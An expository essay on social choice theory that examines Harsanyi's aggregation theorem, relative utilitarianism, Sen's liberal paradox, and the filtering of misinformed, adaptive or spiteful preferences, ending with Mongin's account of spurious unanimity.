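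The economist John Weymark later made the objection more precise. If we square the expected utility of every lottery on Ann's scale, the squares still rank the lotteries in her order of preference. Society's ranking then follows a sum of square roots of the new numbers. Ann's preferences give us no reason to use the original numbers rather than the squares, so the plain sum seems to result from a convenient choice of notation.

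Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which well-being can be measured and compared, and everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Total well-being is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the square roots sum to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's sum ranks the equal outcome higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it is.

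The same square root describes how cautious each person is about risk. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of about 1.58, the same as the utility of 2.5 units for certain. Likewise, the outcome (10, 0) is exactly as good for society as (2.5, 2.5). Under Harsanyi's premises, society must be as averse to inequality between people as each person is to risk in their own life. A prioritarian who accepts the theorem must therefore also hold that it is correct to be cautious about one's own well-being, while a utilitarian must hold that it is not.

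The utilitarian claim is called Bernoulli's hypothesis, which the philosopher John Broome traces to Daniel Bernoulli. Under this hypothesis, one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. If this is true, vNM utility rises linearly with well-being, and Harsanyi's sum is a sum of well-being. Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight because it implies that staking all your well-being on a fair double-or-nothing bet is just as good for you as declining the bet.

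As a remedy, Broome suggests using the hypothesis as a definition. If well-being has no quantities of its own, we can define them through gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, goes further, arguing that words like "well-being" were indeterminate before decision theory, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's side length, surface area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague doctrine precise, and there is no independent quantity of well-being that he failed to add up. Greaves concludes that the critique raises only a minor semantic issue.

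How convincing this is depends on the rival measures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, each of which needs an assumption of its own.

| How to measure an outcome's value | What the method assumes |
|---|---|
| How many people in this outcome are worth one person in a good outcome | Moral value is already a sum across people |
| How many years in this state are worth one year in a good state | Well-being adds up over time, with no diminishing returns to a longer life |
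| How much pleasure alone would be equally good | Different goods, such as pleasure and achievement, do not affect each other's value |
| How many barely noticeable steps of pleasure lie above zero | Only pleasure matters, and every step is worth the same to everyone |
| The level of some hormone or nerve activity | The same bodily change always has the same effect on well-being |
| Which exchanges of one outcome for another are equally good | A person can rank exchanges as well as outcomes |

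The method in the last row requires the fewest assumptions, but it can give different utilities from gambles. Suppose Ann finds that exchanging a coconut for an apple is as good as exchanging an apple for a banana. This method gives the apple a utility of 0.5, while her gambles gave it 0.4. Greaves may be right that there is no better reason to call one number "well-being" than the other, but the difference still matters to a designer. Ann prefers a 0.45 chance of a banana to a certain apple, since 0.45 exceeds 0.4. If Bob gets a coconut either way, a rule that adds expected exchange values violates strong Pareto, because it ranks the apple higher, at 0.5. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the numbers we get from gambles, but it doesn't support adding up satisfaction ratings unless they happen to agree with the gambles.

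Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining anything. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has an independent measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. For each person, the measure must order these outcomes as that person does, but it need not be related to gambles. The crucial assumption is that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while obeying expected utility and Pareto indifference.

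By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's utility is then a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. If one unit of well-being moves from Bob to Ann, the total stays the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and Ann's weighted utility must rise by as much as Bob's falls. This holds whatever levels they start from, so a unit of well-being must add the same amount to a given person's utility at every level. Given some technical conditions, each person's vNM utility is therefore a straight-line function of their well-being. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must also rank options by a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights may be unequal.

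The crucial assumption fails with square-root utilities. The utilitarian is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the two square roots must have equal weights. But equal weights rank (5, 5) above both, even though all three have the same total. She would have to give up either expected utility or the Pareto condition for lotteries. I think Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the theorem bears on classical utilitarianism, but if people are reasonably cautious about their own well-being, the theorem is an objection to it.

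### Whether the weights compare people

If a rule gives Ann a weight of 0.6 and Bob a weight of 0.4, Ann's move from a coconut to a banana counts 1.5 times as much as Bob's. Philosophers disagree about whether this compares Ann's well-being with Bob's and, if so, where the comparison comes from.

Broome argued that the theorem presupposes interpersonal comparisons of well-being. Society's ranking must be complete, so society has to rank a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob against the reverse, and doing so already weighs Ann's gain against Bob's loss. Richard Jeffrey held in 1971 that the comparisons follow from the theorem. Given everyone's own rankings and a social ranking we judge fair, we can work out how one person's gains compare with another's. Harsanyi thought the theorem did not depend on such comparisons, and Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*,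 defends him by treating the weights as constants with units instead of pure numbers.

We can illustrate Nebel's idea with a courier who charges $2 per metre of a parcel's length and $3 per kilogram. The courier adds dollars to dollars, so he doesn't have to decide whether a metre is more than a kilogram. If we measure length in centimetres, the rate becomes $0.02 per centimetre and the price stays the same. Similarly, Ann's weight would convert units of her utility into units of social value, and Bob's weight would convert his.

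Mongin agrees with Broome that there is a hidden assumption about comparability in the premises, but doubts that it comes only from completeness. An observer who ranked some conflicts between Ann and Bob consistently, and left others unranked, would still be making comparisons. Mongin takes the theorem to show that anyone who accepts the Pareto condition and expected utility for society, and who lets people's utilities determine the ranking, must compare gains and losses and cannot give special importance to who is worse off in vNM utility.

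The harder problem for a designer is that the same weights can have different explanations. An observer might count Ann's banana 1.5 times because he thinks she enjoys it more, or because he likes her more. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, note that the ratio of two weights shows how an observer converts one person's utility into another's, but that the ratio depends on the utility scales, which need a separate justification. Jeffrey's derivation has the same limit, because it starts from a social ranking already judged to be fair.

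Different observers may also use different weights. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, adopts each person's preferences when taking their place. This settles how she ranks fruit as Ann and as Bob, but not how being Ann with a banana compares with being Bob with one. The two observers below agree completely about what Ann and Bob each prefer.

| Observer's utility for being | First observer | Second observer |
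|---|---|---|
| Ann with a banana | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ann with a coconut | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob with a banana | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bob with a coconut | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the first observer, giving Ann the banana has an expected utility of 0.6 and giving it to Bob 0.4. For the second, the numbers are reversed. Equal chances of being each person therefore don't guarantee equal weights. Harsanyi argued separately that comparisons between people have a factual basis. Unless an argument of this kind succeeds, impartial observers can disagree about every conflict of interest, and averaging their rankings only raises the question of how to weight the observers.

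### Equal weights from comparable well-being

Suppose we can compare people's levels of well-being. A natural requirement is that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this requirement and Harsanyi's theorem together make everyone's weighted utility the same function of well-being, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If Ann at 10 and Bob at 0 is as good as the reverse, then raising Ann from 0 to 10 must add as much to the sum as raising Bob from 0 to 10. The same is true of any other two levels.

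This requires everyone to be equally cautious. Suppose Ann's vNM utility is the square root of her well-being and Bob's is simply his well-being. Then no pair of weights makes (4, 0) as good as (0, 4) and also makes (9, 0) as good as (0, 9). In the first case, Ann's gain of 2 must count as much as Bob's gain of 4, so his weight must be half of hers. In the second, her gain of 3 must count as much as his gain of 9, so his weight must be a third of hers.

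Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that everyone must share one attitude to risk, but suggest that this may support Bernoulli's hypothesis. If a single attitude must be correct for everyone, risk neutrality is symmetric in a way that no particular degree of caution is. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that one of the premises is false. If people's attitudes to risk in well-being differ and the designer wants to respect them, then impartiality about levels, expected utility and the Pareto condition for lotteries cannot all hold.

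### Scaling every utility from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism sets the units of utility from each person's own ranking, giving their best outcome utility 1 and their worst utility 0, and then adds the utilities without weights.

Karni and Weymark derive this rule from Harsanyi's premises and an impartiality axiom. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in 0–1 utility. Ann's utility is 0.7 for a strawberry and 0.4 for an apple, so her preference for the strawberry has a strength of 0.3, the same as her preference for a 30-point increase in her chance of a banana instead of a coconut. The axiom requires society to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3, society is indifferent only if their weights are equal. Harsanyi's tacit assumption, that for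 each person some pair of lotteries matters to that person alone, guarantees that such cases exist.

Mongin had argued that no symmetry requirement can yield equal weights when we consider only one set of preferences. Karni and Weymark get equal weights by building the utility scale into the axiom. They acknowledge that this is an ethical judgment, which treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. For example, if the options are all pieces of fruit, and Ann has just had lunch while Bob is starving, moving from the worst option to the best counts the same for both.

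The result also depends on which outcomes we use to set the scale. Suppose Ann and Carol prefer the garden to the shed and Bob prefers the shed. Then someone points out that they could also pave the land for parking, which Ann and Carol would hate.

| | Ann | Carol | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, without parking on the list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shed, without parking on the list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
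| Garden, with parking on the list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shed, with parking on the list | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Parking | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shed now wins, even though parking comes last and nobody has changed their preference between the garden and the shed. Bob could get his way by proposing an option that he doesn't want either.

### Which options should set the scale

Peitler and Schlag ask how much of this dependence on other options is unavoidable. They require society's ranking to obey expected utility, satisfy strong Pareto and stay the same when two people's preferences are swapped (anonymity). Their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives adds that the ranking of a menu cannot depend on preferences about options outside it. Menu independence adds that the ranking of two options cannot change when others leave the menu. No rule satisfies all five requirements.

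Each restriction has a weaker form that applies only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, so that nobody finds it better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it. Provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems:

- If we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives and apply menu independence only to comparable options, the rule must add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the current menu.
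- If we keep menu independence and apply the other restriction only to comparable options, the rule must add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all possible options.

For each person, the proof of the first theorem adds an option that they find as good as the best option on the menu and everyone else finds as bad as the worst. Anonymity and the other axioms imply that society is indifferent between these additions, so the 0–1 utilities must have equal weights. The additions are comparable to the original menu, so we can remove them without changing the ranking. Ann and Carol like parking less than both the garden and the shed, so it is not comparable to them, and the first rule therefore allows it to reverse the result.

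An example from the economist David Pearce shows why one might want to set the scale using outcomes outside the menu. Under one plan, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If only these two plans set the scale, the rule is just a majority vote, and the first plan scores 4 while the second scores 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, getting one fewer toy lowers each of the four from 1 to perhaps 0.999, while the fifth child's recovery is still worth about 1. The first plan still scores 4, but the second scores almost 5.

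Peitler and Schlag also apply the second rule to a monopolist that has no production costs and could charge students and adults different prices. The firm would charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's benefit by its consumer surplus, which is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay, and divide it by the surplus at a price of zero.

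| | Two prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Student surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adult surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Student utility (0–1) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adult utility (0–1) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Adding dollars favors the single price, by $82,500 to $71,250. Adding scaled utilities favors two prices if the groups are the same size, and still does as long as students make up at least about 29% of the buyers. The scaling in effect gives a dollar of student surplus about six times the weight of a dollar of adult surplus. We cannot tell from the surplus figures whether this corrects for students having less money or ignores how much more adults value the product.

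Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can actually achieve. They recommend the wider rule for policy, where a government makes many yes-or-no decisions and should be consistent across them. They warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

The wider rule still requires someone to say which outcomes are possible, and including one that a person dreads can bring their other utilities close together. This effect saves the fifth child in Pearce's example. But if Ann is terrified of snakes and a reptile house is among the possible uses of the land, she loses most of her influence on the choice between the garden and the shed.

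## Deciding which preferences the condition should apply to

If the reptile house would hold only tortoises, Ann's terror of snakes rests on a mistake, and a designer would want to correct her ranking before using it to set her scale. The designer might also want to correct preferences that people share. Suppose Ann and Bob both want to edge their garden with a herb they think is parsley, but the designer knows it is hemlock. If weak Pareto applies to their actual preferences, society must still rank the hemlock above a bare border.

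### Respecting preferences or well-being

One reason to respect a unanimous preference is that the decision belongs to the people who share it. A different reason is that we want them to be better off, and they usually know what is good for them. The first reason favors planting the hemlock, perhaps after a warning, and the second favors leaving the border bare.

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) ties each reason to its own principle. A democratic principle links what individuals prefer to what should come about, and a principle of general good links what is good for individuals to what is good overall. Broome calls the usual Pareto condition an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences to the general good.

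The hybrid would follow from the principle of general good if people always preferred what was better for them. In 1957 the economist J. de V. Graaff made this true by definition, treating a person's welfare ranking and preference ranking as identical. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, finds this extraordinary. He writes that he would rather go on smoking even if stopping would be better for him on the whole, with the frustrated craving taken into account.

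Mongin also separates preferences from votes and tastes, which people often confuse with them.

| What people agree on | Why the agreement may not settle the matter |
|---|---|
| Their votes | Everyone may vote for a candidate for strategic reasons, including people who like her least |
| Their tastes | Liking books more than exercise gives nobody a claim to a larger library budget, even if everyone has the same taste |
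| Their preferences | Everyone may want a bridge without having considered how it would redirect trade |
| Their welfare | Something other than welfare may matter too |

Mongin thinks a unanimous vote can still have democratic authority and that the welfare principle deserves serious consideration. But he holds that agreement in preferences should not bind an observer unless the observer also knows and uses people's reasons.

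Mongin illustrates this with the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbor. Everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group, the cynics, wants only the first effect, because they fear the poor will demand a political voice once they are better off. The other group, the sentimentalists, wants only the second. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so everyone supports the bridge. He concludes that the observer has to decide which effects are good, and that the agreement doesn't help with this.

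The argument seems to prove too much. Suppose Ann likes a restaurant for its food and puts up with the music, while Bob likes the music and puts up with the food. They value both features in opposite ways, yet this is no reason to overrule their choice of restaurant. But Ann and Bob are choosing their own evening, whereas the cynics and sentimentalists are also judging how other people should live. The objection is more convincing when preferences are judgments of that kind. (When people agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the facts, there is a further problem.)

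Harsanyi's theorem applies on either reading. The proof needs a ranking for each person that obeys expected utility, and Ann's can rank options by what she prefers or by what is better for her. If the designer uses her preferences, he can learn them by asking her or watching what she does. Using her well-being requires a judgment about what is better for her, and her preferences are only evidence for that.

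### Two readers and one book

The best-known objection to the Pareto condition under certainty comes from Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings in full:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
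| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

In an account quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude dislikes such books but thinks reading this one himself is less dangerous than letting Lewd have it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

Suppose each person has authority over their own reading. We can then compare the outcomes in pairs:

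- If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. He would rather not, so society prefers that nobody read it.
- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He wants to read it, so society prefers that he do so.
- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by weak Pareto society does too.

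Society therefore prefers Prude reading to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, it prefers another.

Sen's theorem generalizes the example by showing that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, satisfy weak Pareto, give each of at least two people authority over at least one pair of options, and always avoid cycles. The theorem doesn't involve gambles or comparisons of well-being. It also doesn't assume Arrow's independence as a separate condition, although each person's authority over a pair holds regardless of what else is available.

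A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, so it must override somebody's authority. Suppose each reader's best outcome has utility 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.

| Weights (Prude, Lewd) | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads | Whose authority the rule overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| 3, 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | Lewd's |
| 1, 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Prude's |

Any other positive weights also override at least one person's authority, because they all rank Prude reading above Lewd reading. A designer who accepts Harsanyi's theorem and counts both people's actual preferences cannot protect both private spheres by adjusting the weights.

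### Ways out of the cycle

One response is to narrow people's rights. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism includes no presumption in favor of free choice when one person's choice affects others' welfare. Prude minds what Lewd reads, so on this view Lewd has no protected choice. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, objects that liberalism would then add nothing, because a right to read the book only when nobody else minds gives Lewd no more than the Pareto condition already does. Typical disputes about liberty concern books, clothes or opinions that other people do object to.

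A less drastic version lets people keep their rights or waive them. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, starts from the outcome in which each gets his way about his own reading, so Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Prude can therefore waive his right not to read the book in order to keep it from Lewd, and society may then rank Prude reading above nobody reading.

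This approach violates independence. Suppose the only copy of the book is in a language that Lewd cannot read and could not learn. Prude then has nothing to gain by waiving his right, so society should rank nobody reading above Prude reading. The ranking of these two outcomes therefore depends on whether a third, Lewd reading the book, is feasible. Chang accepts this because the bargaining value of Lewd's right depends on what he could do with it.

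A designer who has only the two rankings also can't infer that both people would agree to the bargain, since someone can prefer a bargain's result without agreeing to it, just as someone can prefer a candidate without voting for her. Prude might refuse on principle to trade away a right. If he did agree, someone would have to check that he was really reading the book, which would intrude on the private sphere that the right is meant to protect.

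Another response is to limit the Pareto condition. Sen and Williams (1982) argue in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that the strength of a desire doesn't settle its moral importance. If Prude does not want to read a book, and wants even more strongly that Lewd not read it, the second desire need not count for more, because it concerns Lewd's reading and not Prude's own. If rights matter in themselves, or affect how much a desire matters, society may have to reject an outcome that everyone prefers. It can then let Lewd read the book and leave Prude alone.

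This is a drawback, because both would prefer another available outcome. They may try to reach it by signing a contract under which Prude reads and Lewd does not. If the state forbids the contract, it restricts their liberty in order to protect it. If the state allows the contract, they end up with the outcome that the Pareto condition recommended. The best reply is probably that society can let people make such bargains without ranking the result higher. The social ranking is then a guide to what the state should arrange, not to everything that may happen.

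A designer could instead keep the Pareto condition but ignore preferences about other people's lives. Prude is then left with only a preference not to read the book, and Lewd with only a preference to read it. Both now strictly prefer Lewd reading to Prude reading, which reverses their original agreement. Strong Pareto ranks Lewd reading first, nobody reading second and Prude reading last, which removes the cycle.

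This gives the same ranking as letting rights override the Pareto condition, but the designer can now apply Harsanyi's theorem to the filtered preferences. Sen and Williams discuss two economists who take this approach. James Mirrlees would ignore some effects on a person who "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what others read, and he admits that this stretches the meaning of utility. Peter Hammond redefines utility to take account of rights, and acknowledges that the result may have little to do with what individuals prefer.

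The filter also removes preferences that we may want to keep, such as Ann's wish that her daughter recover from an illness or that strangers have enough to eat. Dropping preferences about other people's lives would avoid double counting, since the daughter's utility already includes her recovery, but it would also mean ignoring a unanimous wish to help people outside the group, such as a future generation. Many preferences are also hard to classify. Ann's wish for a garden on land she shares with Bob, for example, concerns both her life and his.

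Sen and Williams mention a milder version, in which something has value only if somebody wants it, but its value need not match the strength of the desire. Lewd's wish to read could then outweigh Prude's stronger wish to stop him. They point out the odd consequence that something could be highly valuable as long as one person wanted it slightly, and worthless as soon as that person stopped wanting it.

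### Misinformed preferences

Harsanyi did not think that people's revealed preferences should always count. He distinguished them from true preferences, which are what people would prefer if they were fully informed and perfectly logical. According to Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, he would also leave out choices people make rashly or in strong excitement.

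The effect of discounting mistaken preferences depends on the kind of mistake, as Regan (1985) argues in *On Preferences and Promises*. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles without telling him. Jones wants the trip only as a means of seeing Brown, so discounting that preference serves his own aim. The hemlock case is similar, because Ann and Bob want something to cook with. Filtering saves the condition in these cases, because the condition still requires society to respect what people are trying to achieve.

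Correcting the mistake and asking again is safer than guessing what people would say. Once Ann and Bob know about the hemlock, she might want real parsley while he prefers a bare border. Correcting a shared mistake can therefore end an agreement as well as improve it. An aggregation rule that uses only people's reports will not detect errors that everyone makes.

Ultimate preferences are harder to correct. Suppose Ann wants above all to be an artist, and she acquired this ambition as a child because she wrongly thought it would please her parents. The philosopher Richard Brandt would test such a desire by asking whether it would survive a course of "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person confronts the relevant facts. If it would not, a filter based on this test discards it.

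Regan asks why someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is the basic good should accept this filter. Ann actually has the ambition, whereas the preference that would replace it is hypothetical. It is unclear how satisfying the hypothetical preference does her any good if she gets something she does not want.

One could answer that she should undergo the therapy first, so that her actual preferences improve, but her new preferences may be harder to satisfy and leave her frustrated. To argue instead that she will enjoy life more is to assume that enjoyment is the real good. Many philosophers adopted the preference view because they thought there was more to the good than enjoyment.

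Regan agrees that people should deliberate about what they ultimately want, but argues that a pure preference theory can't explain why. A designer who filters ultimate preferences therefore needs an account of well-being that doesn't reduce to getting what one wants, and so will be using the second reading of the Pareto condition.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster named this problem after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Suppose a village can open its school to girls or keep it for boys. The boys prefer to keep it, and the girls, who have never expected to go, say they would rather stay at home. If the condition applies to these preferences, the village must keep the girls out.

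The girls may not be making any factual mistake, so the filter for misinformation may not help. Sen and Williams observe that someone living under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. They add that it can be important to give someone a fair deal even if that person does not particularly want one. The milder view that only desired things have value does especially badly here, because it implies that if oppression removes the last trace of a desire for freedom, it also removes the value of freedom.

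Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 does not help either, because each girl still has a higher utility for staying at home than for school. Three other remedies are available.

The most direct way to restrict the Pareto condition is to discount preferences that people formed because they had few options, but this would remove many harmless ones. Someone who learned to like coconuts because there were no bananas may now really enjoy coconuts. The history of a preference is a reason to look at it more closely, but it doesn't show that satisfying the preference would be bad for the person.

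A better test is what the girls would want after experiencing both lives. This still relies partly on their own judgment, and in practice the village could open the school and ask them later. But schooling changes what people want as well as what they know. A woman who went to school and her sister who stayed at home may be equally glad of the lives they had. The test then doesn't give a single answer, and someone has to decide which sister is better placed to judge.

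The remaining remedy is to judge the girls' lives by something other than their preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued for this in her work on women who accept hunger or unequal pay because they have never known anything else. She proposes a list of capabilities, including health and education, that every person should have. On this approach, the agreement in the village carries little weight, because school is better for the girls whatever they say now.

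A list of this kind lets us keep the well-being reading but gives up on respect for preferences. This seems right in the case of the school, where keeping the girls out also limits what they can later want. But it has a drawback that doesn't arise with Jones, who will thank us when he learns where Brown lives. The people whose preferences we override may never agree that we were right, and they already have the least say in what happens to them.

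### Spiteful preferences

If Ann wants the garden partly to annoy her neighbor Carol, her spite will rarely produce unanimity if Carol is in the group, because Carol will object. Spite matters more for the weighted sum, where many people's mild pleasure in Carol's annoyance can add up to more than her loss. It can still affect the Pareto condition if the victim is outside the group, so that her objection doesn't prevent unanimity, or if the spite is mutual.

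To illustrate the second case, suppose Ann and Bob can keep a truce or start a feud. The truce gives each of them 5 units of well-being, and the feud gives each 3. Each person's utility equals their own well-being minus 1.5 times the other's.

| | Well-being of each | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| Truce | 5 | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 |
| Feud | 3 | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 |

Both prefer the feud, because each minds the other's gain more than their own loss. Weak Pareto requires society to prefer the feud too if the condition applies to preferences, but the truce if it applies to well-being.

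Harsanyi himself excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He explained in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* that we take other people's aims into account out of goodwill toward them, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help them hurt another.

This reason is attractive, but it differs from the one that justified ignoring Jones's trip to Chicago. A sadist can be perfectly informed and logical, so we can't claim to be giving him what he really wants. We are applying a moral standard to his preferences before we count them. Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that the Pareto condition would lose most of its individualistic meaning if it referred to the preferences people ought to have by some ethical standard. Excluding spite preserves a Pareto condition about well-being or acceptable preferences, but it abandons the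 idea that social judgments should rest only on what individuals happen to want.

The well-being reading may not even exclude spite. In the table, we measured well-being without the satisfaction Ann and Bob get from harming each other. But if they enjoy harming each other, someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure has to count that enjoyment, unless they also accept Harsanyi's moral reason for leaving it out.

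Filtering also raises a technical problem, because Harsanyi's theorem applies to filtered preferences only if they obey expected utility. In the feud this is easy to arrange, since we can drop the term for the other person and keep the rest. But suppose Ann enjoys her garden only when Bob has none. Her utility doesn't split into one part about her garden and another about Bob, so we would have to invent a filtered ranking for her.

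The designer also needs to know people's motives. Two people may rank the garden, the shed and parking in the same order, one because she likes flowers and the other because he wants to annoy Carol. An aggregation rule that receives only rankings has to treat these two people alike. To treat them differently, it must also take motives as inputs, much as Mongin asks the observer to consider people's reasons.

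### Giving weight to something besides welfare

A designer might want to include rights, desert and fair punishment in an aggregation rule alongside people's utilities. In 2001 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a proof that any such rule must violate weak Pareto in some case. They restate and defend the result in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004).

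Suppose a rule assigns a number to every complete description of the world and gives weight to whether punishments fit crimes. Two legal regimes can then give every person exactly the same utility but receive different scores, because punishments always fit the crime in one and never do in the other. Let the regime with fitting punishments score 10 and the other 9.

Now suppose everyone in the second regime gets a little more of some good they all want, such as money. The proof assumes that the score is continuous in this good, so we can make the gift small enough that the score rises only from 9 to 9.01. Everyone strictly prefers the second regime with the gift, but society still prefers the first. We used the same method earlier to show that weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference, but there we added a small chance of something better instead of money.

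The proof also applies to filtered preferences. Suppose a rule discounts spite or adapted desires, and so gives different scores to two outcomes between which everyone is actually indifferent. If everyone receives a small enough gift in the lower-scoring outcome, they will all actually prefer it, but the rule will still rank it lower. A designer who filters preferences must therefore give up the Pareto condition for unfiltered preferences in some cases.

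The theorem shows that weak Pareto conflicts with such principles of fairness, but it doesn't settle which to reject. Kaplow and Shavell take the conflict as a reason to reject all such principles. Someone who believes punishments should fit crimes can instead conclude that weak Pareto is false. It isn't obvious that a dollar each should make us prefer a system that punishes people arbitrarily.

The severity of the violations depends on the weight given to the other consideration. If fairness can add at most 1 point to a weighted sum of utilities, society will never prefer one option over another by more than 1 point when everyone likes the other at least as much. This is the relaxed condition that Nascimento studied, with ε = 1. A designer can therefore limit the violations in advance by capping the fairness bonus.

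The proof depends on continuity. Chang notes that a rule can rank options by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. The fitting regime then ranks higher when utilities are equal, but lower whenever everyone is even slightly better off under the other regime. This rule satisfies weak Pareto, but it violates Pareto indifference and gives fairness very little influence. A society that obeys expected utility also cannot use it, because expected utility has its own continuity requirement.

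The waiver rule that Chang applied to Prude and Lewd gives fairness a larger role. Society starts from the fairest option and moves away from it only when everyone prefers something else. Kaplow and Shavell objected that under such a rule the smallest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone would waive their right to the fairer option; otherwise, fairness takes priority over welfare.

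In a further reply, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle: A Comment*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the theorem for a single society with one fixed set of utility functions. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, requiring the same ranking of utility levels in every society, whatever else is true of it. Showing that a method must be welfarist in this sense takes further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

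Suppose Ann's utility counts double if she cleared the land and Bob's counts double if he did. In each case society maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights, so it never goes against a unanimous preference. But the ranking also depends on who did the work, which is not a fact about anyone's utility. Harsanyi's theorem allows different weights for different sets of preferences for the same reason.

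Kaplow and Shavell agree with this point but consider it irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they want to exclude apply within a single society. Someone who thinks punishments should fit crimes will not be satisfied if each society looks only at utilities and weights them according to its history. Kaplow and Shavell also think most defenders of fairness would accept the extra assumptions.

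They are right about retribution, but a designer can still let desert affect the weights without violating the Pareto condition if desert depends on facts that are the same under every option, such as who cleared the land last year. If desert depends on the choice itself, the weights can violate the condition. Suppose either Ann or Bob has to clear the land, and the utility of whoever does the work counts double. If Ann clears it, her utility is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2. If Bob clears it, hers is 0.9 and his is 0.3. The first option scores 1.8 and the second 1.5, so society prefers that Ann clear the land, although both Ann and Bob would rather that Bob did.

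## Checking whether people agree for conflicting reasons

Rational people who bear no spite may still agree on a plan only because they disagree about what it will do and which results would be good. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone accepts the same probabilities, so differing beliefs cannot cause it. When people's beliefs about the outcomes do conflict, the designer of an aggregation rule has to decide whether their shared preference should bind society.

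### Two disagreements that cancel out

Mongin first tells the bridge example with conflicting forecasts, unlike the version above, which had no uncertainty. A poor country, L, has old crafts, simple farming and peaceful customs. A bridge would connect it to T, a neighbor that modernized quickly and damaged its traditions and environment in the process. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it.

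One group in L, the modernizers, expects the bridge to bring in goods, people and techniques from T and end a way of life that they consider backward. The traditionalists value that way of life, but they think L is too small to interest businesses in T and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient for the poor. Everyone therefore wants the bridge. Mongin claims that this agreement carries no normative weight and that the organization should not use it to justify funding the bridge.

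The two groups would probably stop agreeing if they settled their factual dispute. The traditionalists would oppose the bridge if they accepted the modernizers' forecast, and the modernizers would lose their main reason for wanting it if they accepted the traditionalists' forecast.

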